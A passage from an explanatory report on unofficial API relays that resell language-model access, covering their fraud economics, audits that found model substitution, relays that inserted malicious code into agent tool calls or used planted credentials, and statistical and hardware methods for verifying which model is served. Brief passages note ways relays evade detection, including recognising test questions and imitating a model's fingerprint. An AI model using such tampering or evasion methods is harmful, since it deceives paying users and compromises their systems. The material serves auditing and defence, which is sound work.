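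If several relays handled the request, a fault in the answer doesn't show which one caused it. Some changes are a normal part of the service, such as converting between two companies' formats or switching to a backup model that the customer has agreed to.

### Four ways to buy the same model

The most direct route to a model is the official endpoint, where the model's maker sells access at its own address. Cloud companies resell many of the same models. For example, VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry alongside Anthropic's own API. An open routing service such as OpenRouter gives access to many providers through one address and discloses where it sends requests. An unofficial relay sells access through its own accounts and doesn't document where requests go.

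| Route | Who can read the request | Who can choose the model | Who is answerable to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official endpoint | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company, sometimes also the maker | Whichever of them runs the model | The cloud company |
| Open routing service | The routing service and the provider it picks | Both | The routing service |
| Unofficial relay | The relay, any further relays and the final provider | All of them | Often nobody identifiable |

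Unofficial relays can use documented services as one step in an undocumented chain. Okta, which sells login systems, notes that sophisticated sellers may connect to their models through OpenRouter or LiteLLM.

### How relays can undercut the official price

In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Willison (2026) highlighted Matt Lenhard's investigation of resellers who pool access keys from many sources and sell use of the pool at a discount. Some keys come from free trials. Others come from accounts that the sellers opened with stolen cards, or paid for before reversing the charges through the bank. Some sellers route requests through a company's unprotected customer-support chatbot.

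Willison thinks the trade is mostly in China. Its customers want cheap tokens or access from a blocked region, and some use the answers to train other models. Lenhard's main source was a Chinese-language forum thread, which is good evidence of how the sellers work but not of the market's size.

The discounts can be extreme. skybrian, in a post of the same title, quotes Lenhard's example of a package worth $3,333 of official Anthropic credit that sold for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer paid some $60, less than 2% of the official price. The article converts this to "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would mean the buyer paid far more than the official price. The figure is probably 0.13 *yuan* per dollar of credit.

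Okta found a seller charging 5–15% of the official price. The seller explained on its website that it collected cloud accounts with free starting credit and spread customers' requests across them. An exposed status page showed 881 registered users, and a similar service also had fewer than 1,000. Okta believes the Chinese-language sellers are much larger.

Many relays run on One API or its offshoot New API, which are both free programs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) puts New API's downloads at 1.25 million. Companies also use such software legitimately to manage their own keys, so this figure isn't a count of shady relays.

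A steep discount therefore doesn't prove that a model is fake, because a seller who gets the real one for almost nothing can sell it cheaply. But when free credit runs out or providers close fraudulent accounts, the seller needs another source and can easily substitute a cheaper model under the same name. Operators can also earn money from the prompts, which the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by Okta, describes as a key source of additional revenue.

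### The audit of 17 services

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", its term for unofficial relays that also get around the model makers' regional restrictions.

To find shadow APIs, the researchers started with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, that had public code. The code for 92 of these papers used a language model through an API, and the code for 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of those services, collected new addresses from the results, and repeated this until no more turned up. By 6 December 2025 they had found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

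The researchers tested three of the services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They used eight models from each, made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and compared these 24 endpoints with the official APIs. They used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. This program sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), LLMmap identified a different model from the one the endpoint claimed to serve. For another three (12.5%), it identified the claimed model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. In the researchers' tests on their own endpoints, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, so random errors could not explain the 11 mismatches.

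The failures are a mixed group, though:

| What LLMmap found instead of the advertised model | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another company | 4 |
| A non-reasoning model instead of its reasoning sibling | 2 |
| A larger or newer model from the same company | 4 |
| An older version of the same model | 1 |

Only the top two rows clearly suggest a seller cutting costs, and two of the cases in them are doubtful. Services A and E claimed to sell GPT-5, and LLMmap identified both as GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, both services scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% when the researchers tested it directly. GLM-4-9B would probably have done about as badly, so either LLMmap misidentified the model or the services used different models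 for the two tests.

The researchers also measured how much accuracy users lost compared with the official APIs. These are averages in percentage points:

| Subject | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science (AIME 2025, GPQA) | 9.81 | 2.64 | 6.46 |
| Medicine and law (MedQA, LegalBench) | 16.96 | 15.71 | 14.75 |

On AIME, service A scored 40.00 points lower than the official API with Gemini-2.5-pro and 38.89 points lower with DeepSeek-Reasoner. Service E did much better, and its GPT-5-mini scored 1.18 points higher than the official one on GPQA.

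Almost all of the loss in medicine and law came from one model, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three relays. On LegalBench, the relays were 40.10 to 42.73 points behind Google. But LLMmap had identified the model correctly at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The relays' MedQA scores were within one point of each other, so they may have a common cause, such as a shared supplier, but the researchers could not establish one.

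The relays also responded differently to harmful requests. In one test of a method for getting around safeguards, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the relays. A safety researcher using a relay would have thought the model safer than it was.

These results don't give a rate of fraud for relays in general. The 24 endpoints belong to three sellers, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, and all 17 services came from academic code. The researchers also didn't rerun the experiments in any of the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many report results from the wrong model.

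### A newer test of 20 relays

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). For each model, they picked 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API.

Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave measurably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. One relay got 41% of its Opus answers right, while the official API got them all right. The smallest flagged gap was under six percentage points.

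The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy in their sample. A cheap relay may well be a worse choice, but paying full price offers little protection.

A good result one week is poor evidence of how a relay will perform the next. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays had measurable differences in both rounds, three had them only in the first, and two only in the second. One of those two, which charged the official price, had matched Astra in the first round but was 25 points behind it in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so it may have been sending some requests to a model with older knowledge.

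Worse answers from a relay don't prove that it substituted another model, since the relay may have added instructions that make the real model answer worse. One relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests meant for Opus, while the official API refused one. When the researchers excluded refusals, they found no difference between the two.

### Relays that altered tool calls

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether 28 paid relays and 400 free ones tampered with tool calls or misused credentials:

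| What the researchers observed | Number of relays |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet | 1 |

About 2% of relays inserted code. The figure for paid relays is very uncertain, because one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Credential theft was more common and is harder for users to notice, because the answers can be normal.

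Wu and colleagues found no inserted malicious content in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible, because if 2% of relays insert code, a random group of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent no credentials and ran no long agent sessions, so they could have missed a relay that attacks only requests that contain something worth stealing.

Four relays did return tool calls that the request had forbidden. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one relay, and all were for a dummy tool that did nothing. A fault in translating between formats could explain this. Still, the developer can't rely on a relay to pass on her restrictions, so the harness has to enforce them and ask before running a risky command.

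Many users have turned off their agent's requests for permission. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy services, which strangers used for 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was in a mode that let it act without asking. People who use a poorly protected service they happen to find are probably less careful than most, so this share may not apply to other users.

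### Rerouting that providers disclose

Official providers also answer some requests with a different model, but they announce it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some queries on certain topics instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, users receive a message when the less powerful model is responding.

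Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The share of answers affected could be quite different, because one coding session can involve hundreds of requests. That share will also depend on the work. The developer's code-review plugin checks programs for mistakes, including security flaws, so it might trigger the cybersecurity safeguard more often than most tools.

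This differs from a relay's hidden substitution because the maker publishes the rule, names the replacement and tells the user when it applies. She still has to take the maker's word for it. If she uses a relay, the notice may not reach her, and she could mistake disclosed rerouting for cheating by the relay, so she should avoid questions on the restricted topics when she compares a relay with the official API.

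Automatic routing is another disclosed practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered both a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and a router chose between them for each message. OpenRouter's automatic option also picks a model for each request and names it in the response. In both cases the user has agreed to let the service choose, so the useful check is whether it chose from the models it advertises.

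### What the user can check

Checking the address is the best of the simple checks, because a relay can't make its own address look like the provider's. If the address that `/status` displays matches the one in Anthropic's documentation, the request goes straight to Anthropic and only Anthropic can choose the model. If a cloud company resells the model, the address should belong to that company. An employer may have a good reason to use its own gateway, so a user who sees an unfamiliar address at work should ask the administrator about it. The user should repeat the check when opening a new project, since a settings file can redirect the agent.

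**Contract.** She should look for a registered company, terms that name the model and any fallback, and a statement of where requests go. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services they studied, and that four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote. A contract can't show which model ran, but it gives her someone to hold responsible. Some relays display a "model verification passed" badge on their price pages, but this is only the seller's own claim.

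**Billing.** A bill is useful evidence if it comes from the provider. Suppose a user has her own account with the provider and gives a gateway her key. The provider's usage page then lists the requests by model, and the gateway can't edit it. If her agent made 100 requests and the page shows 60, the gateway answered the other 40 some other way, perhaps from stored answers or with another model.

A bill from a relay that uses its own accounts is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues could check the balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly what the reported usage implied, to the cent. But for a question that the official API counted as 36 input tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. Across the study, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API for identical requests, and at least one of them charged for the extra tokens. These relays may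 have added hidden instructions or inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which. A customer can detect such a surplus by sending one short request to both APIs, though many relay customers have no official access.

**Response data.** The model name in a response is weak evidence of which model produced it. In Wu and colleagues' second round, the returned names mostly matched the request, even though eight relays gave measurably different answers from the official API. Other fields can contain accidental clues. Okta found an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform in an example response on one seller's website. When Okta tested the service, the identifiers no longer fit that pattern, so the seller may have changed its supplier or started rewriting them.

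A buyer who sees an unexpected name or identifier in a response has reason to ask the seller for an explanation, but seeing the expected one proves almost nothing. The responses are still worth saving, along with the date, address, requested model and token counts. If the answers get worse, the buyer can send the same questions again and compare the results, or use the saved answers in a statistical test of the model's identity.

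## Testing which model an API serves

A developer who doubts her relay can put the same questions to the relay and to a source she trusts, then compare the answers. Even the same model's answers will vary, because models generate each token partly at random, with the amount of randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. She can use a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

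### Asking a model for its name

Asking a model what it is is simple but unreliable. *CAPTA* (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) gave the exact model. Another 56.4% were partly right, mostly naming just the company or model family, and 35.6% were wrong. Even a consistent answer can be false, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini all ten times.

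Reasoning models may be better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. Knowing only the family doesn't help a customer who pays for Claude Opus and suspects she is getting a cheaper Claude model.

A relay can also use a system prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's message, to tell the model how to identify itself. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often.

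### False alarms, power and cost

Let P be the distribution of answers from the trusted reference, and Q the distribution from the suspect endpoint. The test has to decide between two hypotheses:

```
H0:  P = Q for every prompt
H1:  P ≠ Q for at least one prompt
```

The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test rejects H0 when H0 is true. A false alarm could lead the user to accuse an honest provider. Power is the probability that the test rejects H0 when H0 is false. The query count is the number of requests the test needs. The user chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, commonly 5%, and rejects H0 if the p-value is below that rate. She can then increase power by sending more requests.

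A relay can make detection harder by substituting the model in only some requests. If it sends a fraction ε of them to a substitute whose answers have distribution R, the user sees a mixture:

```
Q = (1 − ε) · P + ε · R
```

A benchmark shows how much this raises the cost. Suppose the real model answers 84% of the questions correctly and the substitute 37%. This is about the gap between Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and the relays' version on medical questions. The number of questions *n* that each endpoint has to answer is approximately:

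```
n = [ a·√(2·p̄·(1 − p̄)) + b·√(p₁·(1 − p₁) + p₂·(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected scores at the two endpoints, and p̄ is their average. The value of *a* is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power. If the relay substitutes the model in every request, p₁ = 0.84, p₂ = 0.37 and p̄ = 0.605, so *n* is about 16. If it substitutes the model in a fifth of requests, p₂ rises to 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.746, and *n* rises to about 290.

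| Share of requests that go to the substitute | Expected score at the relay | Questions per endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0% | 16 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 56 |
| 20% | 74.6% | 290 |
| 5% | 81.7% | 4,040 |

The formula assumes the answers are independent and is only approximate for small samples, so it would be sensible to ask a few more than 16 questions. The bigger limitation is that a benchmark detects only differences in accuracy. A substitute that scores as well as the real model would pass, so researchers have developed tests that compare the answers themselves.

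### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem in terms of two distributions and proposed a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If both endpoints run the same model, answers from different endpoints should resemble each other as much as answers from the same endpoint do. The statistic measures any shortfall:

```
MMD = average similarity within P
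    + average similarity within Q
    − 2 × average similarity between P and Q
```

The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same character. Suppose the reference endpoint returns "cat" and "car", and the suspect endpoint returns "dog" and "dot". The two answers from each endpoint match in two positions. Of the four pairs across endpoints, only "cat" and "dot" match in one position, and the others match in none, so the average similarity is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

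A permutation test shows whether 3.5 is unusually large. It pools the four answers, divides them into two pairs in every possible way, and recalculates the MMD each time. The other two divisions give −1 and −2.5. The actual division gives the highest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no evidence of a difference. A real test uses hundreds of answers and about a thousand random divisions.

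Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected ten answers to each. The median power was 77.4% against compressed versions and versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test detected replacement by a different model every time, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

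They then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Compressing weights to 16 bits is common and nearly harmless, so they flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers were also less varied than expected, so a changed sampling setting could explain the difference as well as a different model could.

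All the endpoints hosted by Together AI passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that their co-author Liang co-founded the company, but they also published their code and a million model answers, so others can repeat the test.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a dishonest provider would find harder to recognise. Sending the same prompt ten times looks suspicious, so their test sends each prompt to the API only once. In return, the user needs an authentic copy of the model on her own machine. The test works as follows:

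1. Take 100 prompts from real users' conversations.
2. Send each prompt once to the API, and run it 100 times on the local copy.
3. Use the local copy to score every answer. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability, with the most likely at rank 1. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so unlikely wording gives a high score.
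4. For each prompt, find the position of the API's score *s* among the 100 local scores. *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties:

```
r = ( number of local scores below s + U × number equal to s ) / 100
```

5. Sort the *n* values of *r* from lowest to highest and measure how unevenly they are spread between 0 and 1, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

```
ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i )²
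```

6. Reject H0 if evenly spread values would give an ω² this large less than 5% of the time.

For example, if *s* is higher than 62 local scores and tied with four others, and *U* is 0.5, then *r* is 0.64. If the API runs the same model, its answers are as typical as the local ones, and *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A weaker substitute would tend to use wording that the real model ranks as unlikely, which pushes *r* towards 1.

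Zhu and colleagues measured their test's average power, the probability that it flags an endpoint, across all shares of substituted requests from none to 100%. Their test averaged 0.39 for Google's Gemma-2-9B with 4-bit compression, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions that disable a model's safeguards, but only 0.049 for the same Gemma model with 8-bit compression, which is no better than flagging 5% of endpoints at random.

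The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One hosting service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it about a fifth of the time, close to the rank test's result.

The test needs the model's weights, so the developer can't use it for Claude. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows how the test works and reroutes the revealing prompts.

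### Fingerprints from obscure facts

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting requires access to the official API but not to the model's weights. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts that are obscure enough for different models to disagree about, but familiar enough for a single model to answer consistently. A repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer, since the test measures agreement with the official API's answers.

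1. Ask the official API to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, such as boiling points and drug half-lives.
2. Ask about each fact several times under different settings, and keep the questions that get a stable answer. GPT-5.4, for example, gave 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The user can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
3. Ask the official API the remaining questions again and count how often it disagrees with its own stored answers. From this count, calculate *p₀*, an upper limit on its disagreement rate with 99% confidence.
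4. Put the *n* questions to the suspect and count its disagreements, *k*. The p-value is the probability of at least *k* disagreements if each question has probability *p₀* of producing one:

```
p-value = Pr(X ≥ k),  where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)
```

Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with itself on 4.3% of its 681 questions, which gives a *p₀* of about 6.4%. The test then rejects an endpoint that disagrees on roughly 8% or more of the questions.

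Fang and colleagues tried the test on 16 models from eight families. It detected all 155 possible substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It rejected none of the 16 controls, in which the suspect was the reference model.

Sixteen controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 17%, 16 trials would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶), so the result does not rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence. A later round with 28 controls also produced no false alarms. If all 44 trials were independent, they would lower the upper limit on the false alarm rate to about 7%, but 15 of the models appear in both rounds.

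The researchers also compared several tests on five models under six deployment settings, with different temperatures, system prompts and added documents:

| Test | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions detected out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting | 0 | 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

The table counts it as a false alarm when Model Equality Testing flags a new system prompt or temperature. But these changes really do alter the distribution of answers, and the test is designed to detect any such change. They are false alarms only for a user who wants to know which model is running and doesn't care how the provider has configured it. A relay's customer usually cares about both, but a changed system prompt doesn't prove that the model is fake. The result for LLMmap also suggests some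 caution about the shadow-API audit that relied on it, though LLMmap raised far fewer false alarms in that audit's own checks.

The developer could run this test from inside Claude Code. Fang and colleagues gave the questions to a model in an agent session and told it to answer from memory. Its answers differed from the stored ones only 0.45% of the time, despite the harness's long system prompt. One audit of GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the most expensive model in the study, cost about $0.67, plus the cost of preparing the questions.

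In a field test of six relay platforms, Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the flagged endpoints were advertised as serving Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. These results suggest that price can matter within a single platform, although the earlier studies found no clear link between price and quality across sellers. The results don't show what caused the differences.

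### How far software-only tests can go

In 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test could reliably expose a provider determined to hide which model it serves. Later work has weakened some of their reasons more than others.

**Compressed models.** Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmarks didn't help much either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The rank test also failed on 8-bit Gemma. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting flagged none of nine compressed deployments, which is good if the user wants to identify the model but not if she is paying for full precision.

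*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a more sensitive test that asks a model for random digits and coin flips. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own bias. IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to compression and to differences in the hosts' software. IRIS can therefore detect small changes, but a user who wants to find only fake models would have to ignore many of the differences it finds.

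**Mixed traffic.** Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when only 20% of answers came from the substitute. Their substitute was an 8-bit version of the same model, which is about the hardest case. Detection is easier when a relay mixes in a different model. When 30% of requests went to a substitute, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only pairs of models that differed enough in a preliminary check.

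IRIS can also estimate the share of substituted requests. It first finds a kind of answer that is rare from the real model and common from the substitute. If *α* is the rate of such answers from the real model, *q* the rate from the substitute and *f* the rate at the suspect endpoint, then:

```
estimated share = (f − α) / (q − α)
```

With rates of 5% for the real model, 65% for the substitute and 17% at the endpoint, the estimated share of responses from the substitute is (17 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 20%. This requires guessing which substitute the relay uses. Without that guess, the method gives only a lower limit on the share.

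In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions detected substitution 95% of the time when 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model. For substitutes of similar quality to the real model, the share had to be 22% to 55%. The simulations replayed saved answers and assumed that the relay randomly chose which requests to send to the substitute. A relay that substitutes only in long coding sessions would pass a test made of short questions.

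Some APIs return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Cai and colleagues considered these the strongest evidence available to software-based tests, but a provider can withhold them, and Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025.

A model's token probabilities vary slightly between machines and software versions, even with identical weights, and these variations can change an answer. Cai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs from commercial services never exactly matched their local ones.

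In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) average out the variation. They send the single letter "x" several times, request one token each time, and average the log probability of each possible token. They repeat this later or at another endpoint, then take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They use a permutation test to check whether the difference is significant.

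Comparing an endpoint's log probabilities with its earlier ones could detect a single step of further training on small open-weight models. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities. The comparison also shows only whether an endpoint has changed, so a relay that served the wrong model from the start would pass.

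**Text alone.** Tests that use only a model's text, not its token probabilities, have become much cheaper and more accurate. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. With forty answers, the test identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. *DistDNA* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy in distinguishing 106 API services using answers to 20 prompts.

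Parikh used the method to check 96 endpoints for open-weight models on OpenRouter, for a total of $7.20. The answers from 92 endpoints matched the advertised model. One of the other four was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were nothing like Maverick's, the model identified itself as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's. The model's stated name was useful here because it agreed with two independent kinds of evidence.

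The other three endpoints are reasons not to accuse a provider too quickly. One behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unresolved, including one that belonged to Mistral, the company that makes the model.

One clear substitution in 96 is far below the mismatch rate in the audit of shadow APIs. The two studies used different methods and also tested different kinds of sellers, as Parikh tested an open routing service while the audit tested unofficial relays.

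**Evasion.** A provider can still recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, which was Cai and colleagues' most serious objection. Fresh, ordinary-looking questions make this harder. Fang and colleagues rewrote their test questions in four other formats, including single questions in everyday language, and each version still detected all ten substitutions they tried. But Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Cai and colleagues considered trusted hardware the most robust defence against this kind of provider.

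**Reasoning effort.** A relay can also run the right model with less reasoning than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) says that existing tests don't check for this. IRIS deliberately leaves it out, on the grounds that a relay that charges by the token gains nothing from producing fewer tokens, but a relay can gain if it charges a flat fee or inflates its token counts. A benchmark of hard problems is the better check, because less reasoning should lower the score.

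**Tool calls.** Most of these tests compare short pieces of text, but an agent's user depends on the model choosing the right tools. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to those choices. It gives the model a fixed set of situations, each with several possible actions, and counts two responses as similar only if the model chose the same action in the same situation. With enough samples, the test will detect any difference in how often the model picks each action.

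### Tests that model makers publish for honest hosts

A host can serve the right weights and still get poor results. After Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, released Kimi K2 Thinking, it began hearing about strange benchmark scores on other hosts' services. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of these cases to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts' services.

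In April 2026 Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of checks that hosts and users can run against its reference results:

| Check | Fault it is meant to catch | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | The host ignores or alters settings such as temperature | Pass required |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
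| AIME 2025 | Memory bugs and compression damage that appear only in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Missing, unnecessary or badly formed tool calls | Reference answers for comparison |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete coding tasks | Not public |

The check on long answers may help detect compressed models. Cai and colleagues found little difference between compressed models and the originals on ordinary benchmarks, but Moonshot reports that long outputs reveal damage that shorter tests miss.

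The tool-call check matters most for agents. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how an earlier version of the program sends Moonshot's prompts to the host, then compares why the model stopped and which tool calls it made with the official results. An engineer ran this test on a deployment with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Based on that work, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation and its list of tools into the text the model reads. An old template can break tool calls even when every weight is correct.

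Such faults may be common. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter did not follow the official template, and some had added system prompts.

The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which suits a hosting company better than a single developer. Moonshot competes with the hosts it is testing, but the hosts can rerun the public checks and dispute the results. The tests are reliable only if the host is honest, because a dishonest one could recognise the published questions and forward them to Moonshot.

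### A protocol for the developer

1. **Get a trusted reference.** For Claude, this means Anthropic's own API at its own address, with an account the developer controls. For an open-weight model, it can be a local copy whose signature she has checked. If she goes through a routing service, she should select one provider and turn off automatic switching to others. Some of Parikh's reference data included answers from the very endpoints he was testing, because he had left the choice of provider to OpenRouter. He had to repeat the comparison with cleaner data.

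2. **Fix the settings.** Use the same exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting, maximum length, tools and system prompt on both sides. If the relay doesn't let her control a setting, a difference may come from that setting. The earlier check on billed input tokens can also point to text that the relay adds.

3. **Choose the sample size beforehand.** She should decide what share of substituted requests she wants to be able to detect, then calculate the number of questions. With the benchmark from the example, about 300 per endpoint would usually reveal substitution in a fifth of requests. She shouldn't check the p-value after every few questions and stop when it drops below 5%, because this produces many more false alarms than 5%. She should also split the reference's answers into two halves and compare them. If the test often finds a difference there, it isn't reliable enough to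 use on the relay.

4. **Interleave the queries.** Alternate between the reference and the relay in random order over the same hours. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes at the hosting company Fireworks about twice a year per endpoint. If the developer tested the reference on Monday and the relay on Friday, an update in between could look like a substitution. The questions should be private and resemble her normal work, and she should send them from her usual account, since a relay can treat customers differently.

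5. **Repeat over time.** Fang and colleagues' questions stayed valid for all 16 models for seven weeks, but after six months one of 11 models no longer matched its stored answers. The reference therefore needs a new check before each round. Frequent testing also calls for a stricter threshold. An honest relay that faces a weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, but the test then needs roughly 630 questions per endpoint instead of 290. A cheaper approach is to keep the weekly test small and treat an alarm only as a reason to run a larger one with new questions.

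## Hardware attestation of the machine that runs the model

A dishonest provider that recognises test questions can send them to the real model and pass every test in the developer's protocol. Hardware attestation gives the developer evidence about the machine itself. A chip in the provider's server signs a statement about the software loaded there, and the developer's software checks the statement before sending a prompt. This works only with providers that choose to offer it.

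### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. Many AI services use a type of TEE called a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete system that runs as a guest on a shared computer, the host, and whoever manages the host can normally read the guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the host never has, and detects tampering. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

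Most of a language model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as the hardware generations that support this.

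Companies mostly advertise TEEs as a way to keep prompts private from the provider's own staff. Identifying the model is a separate use of the same hardware. A service could keep every prompt private and still run the wrong model, so a promise of "private inference" doesn't assure a developer that the right model is running.

### How attestation works

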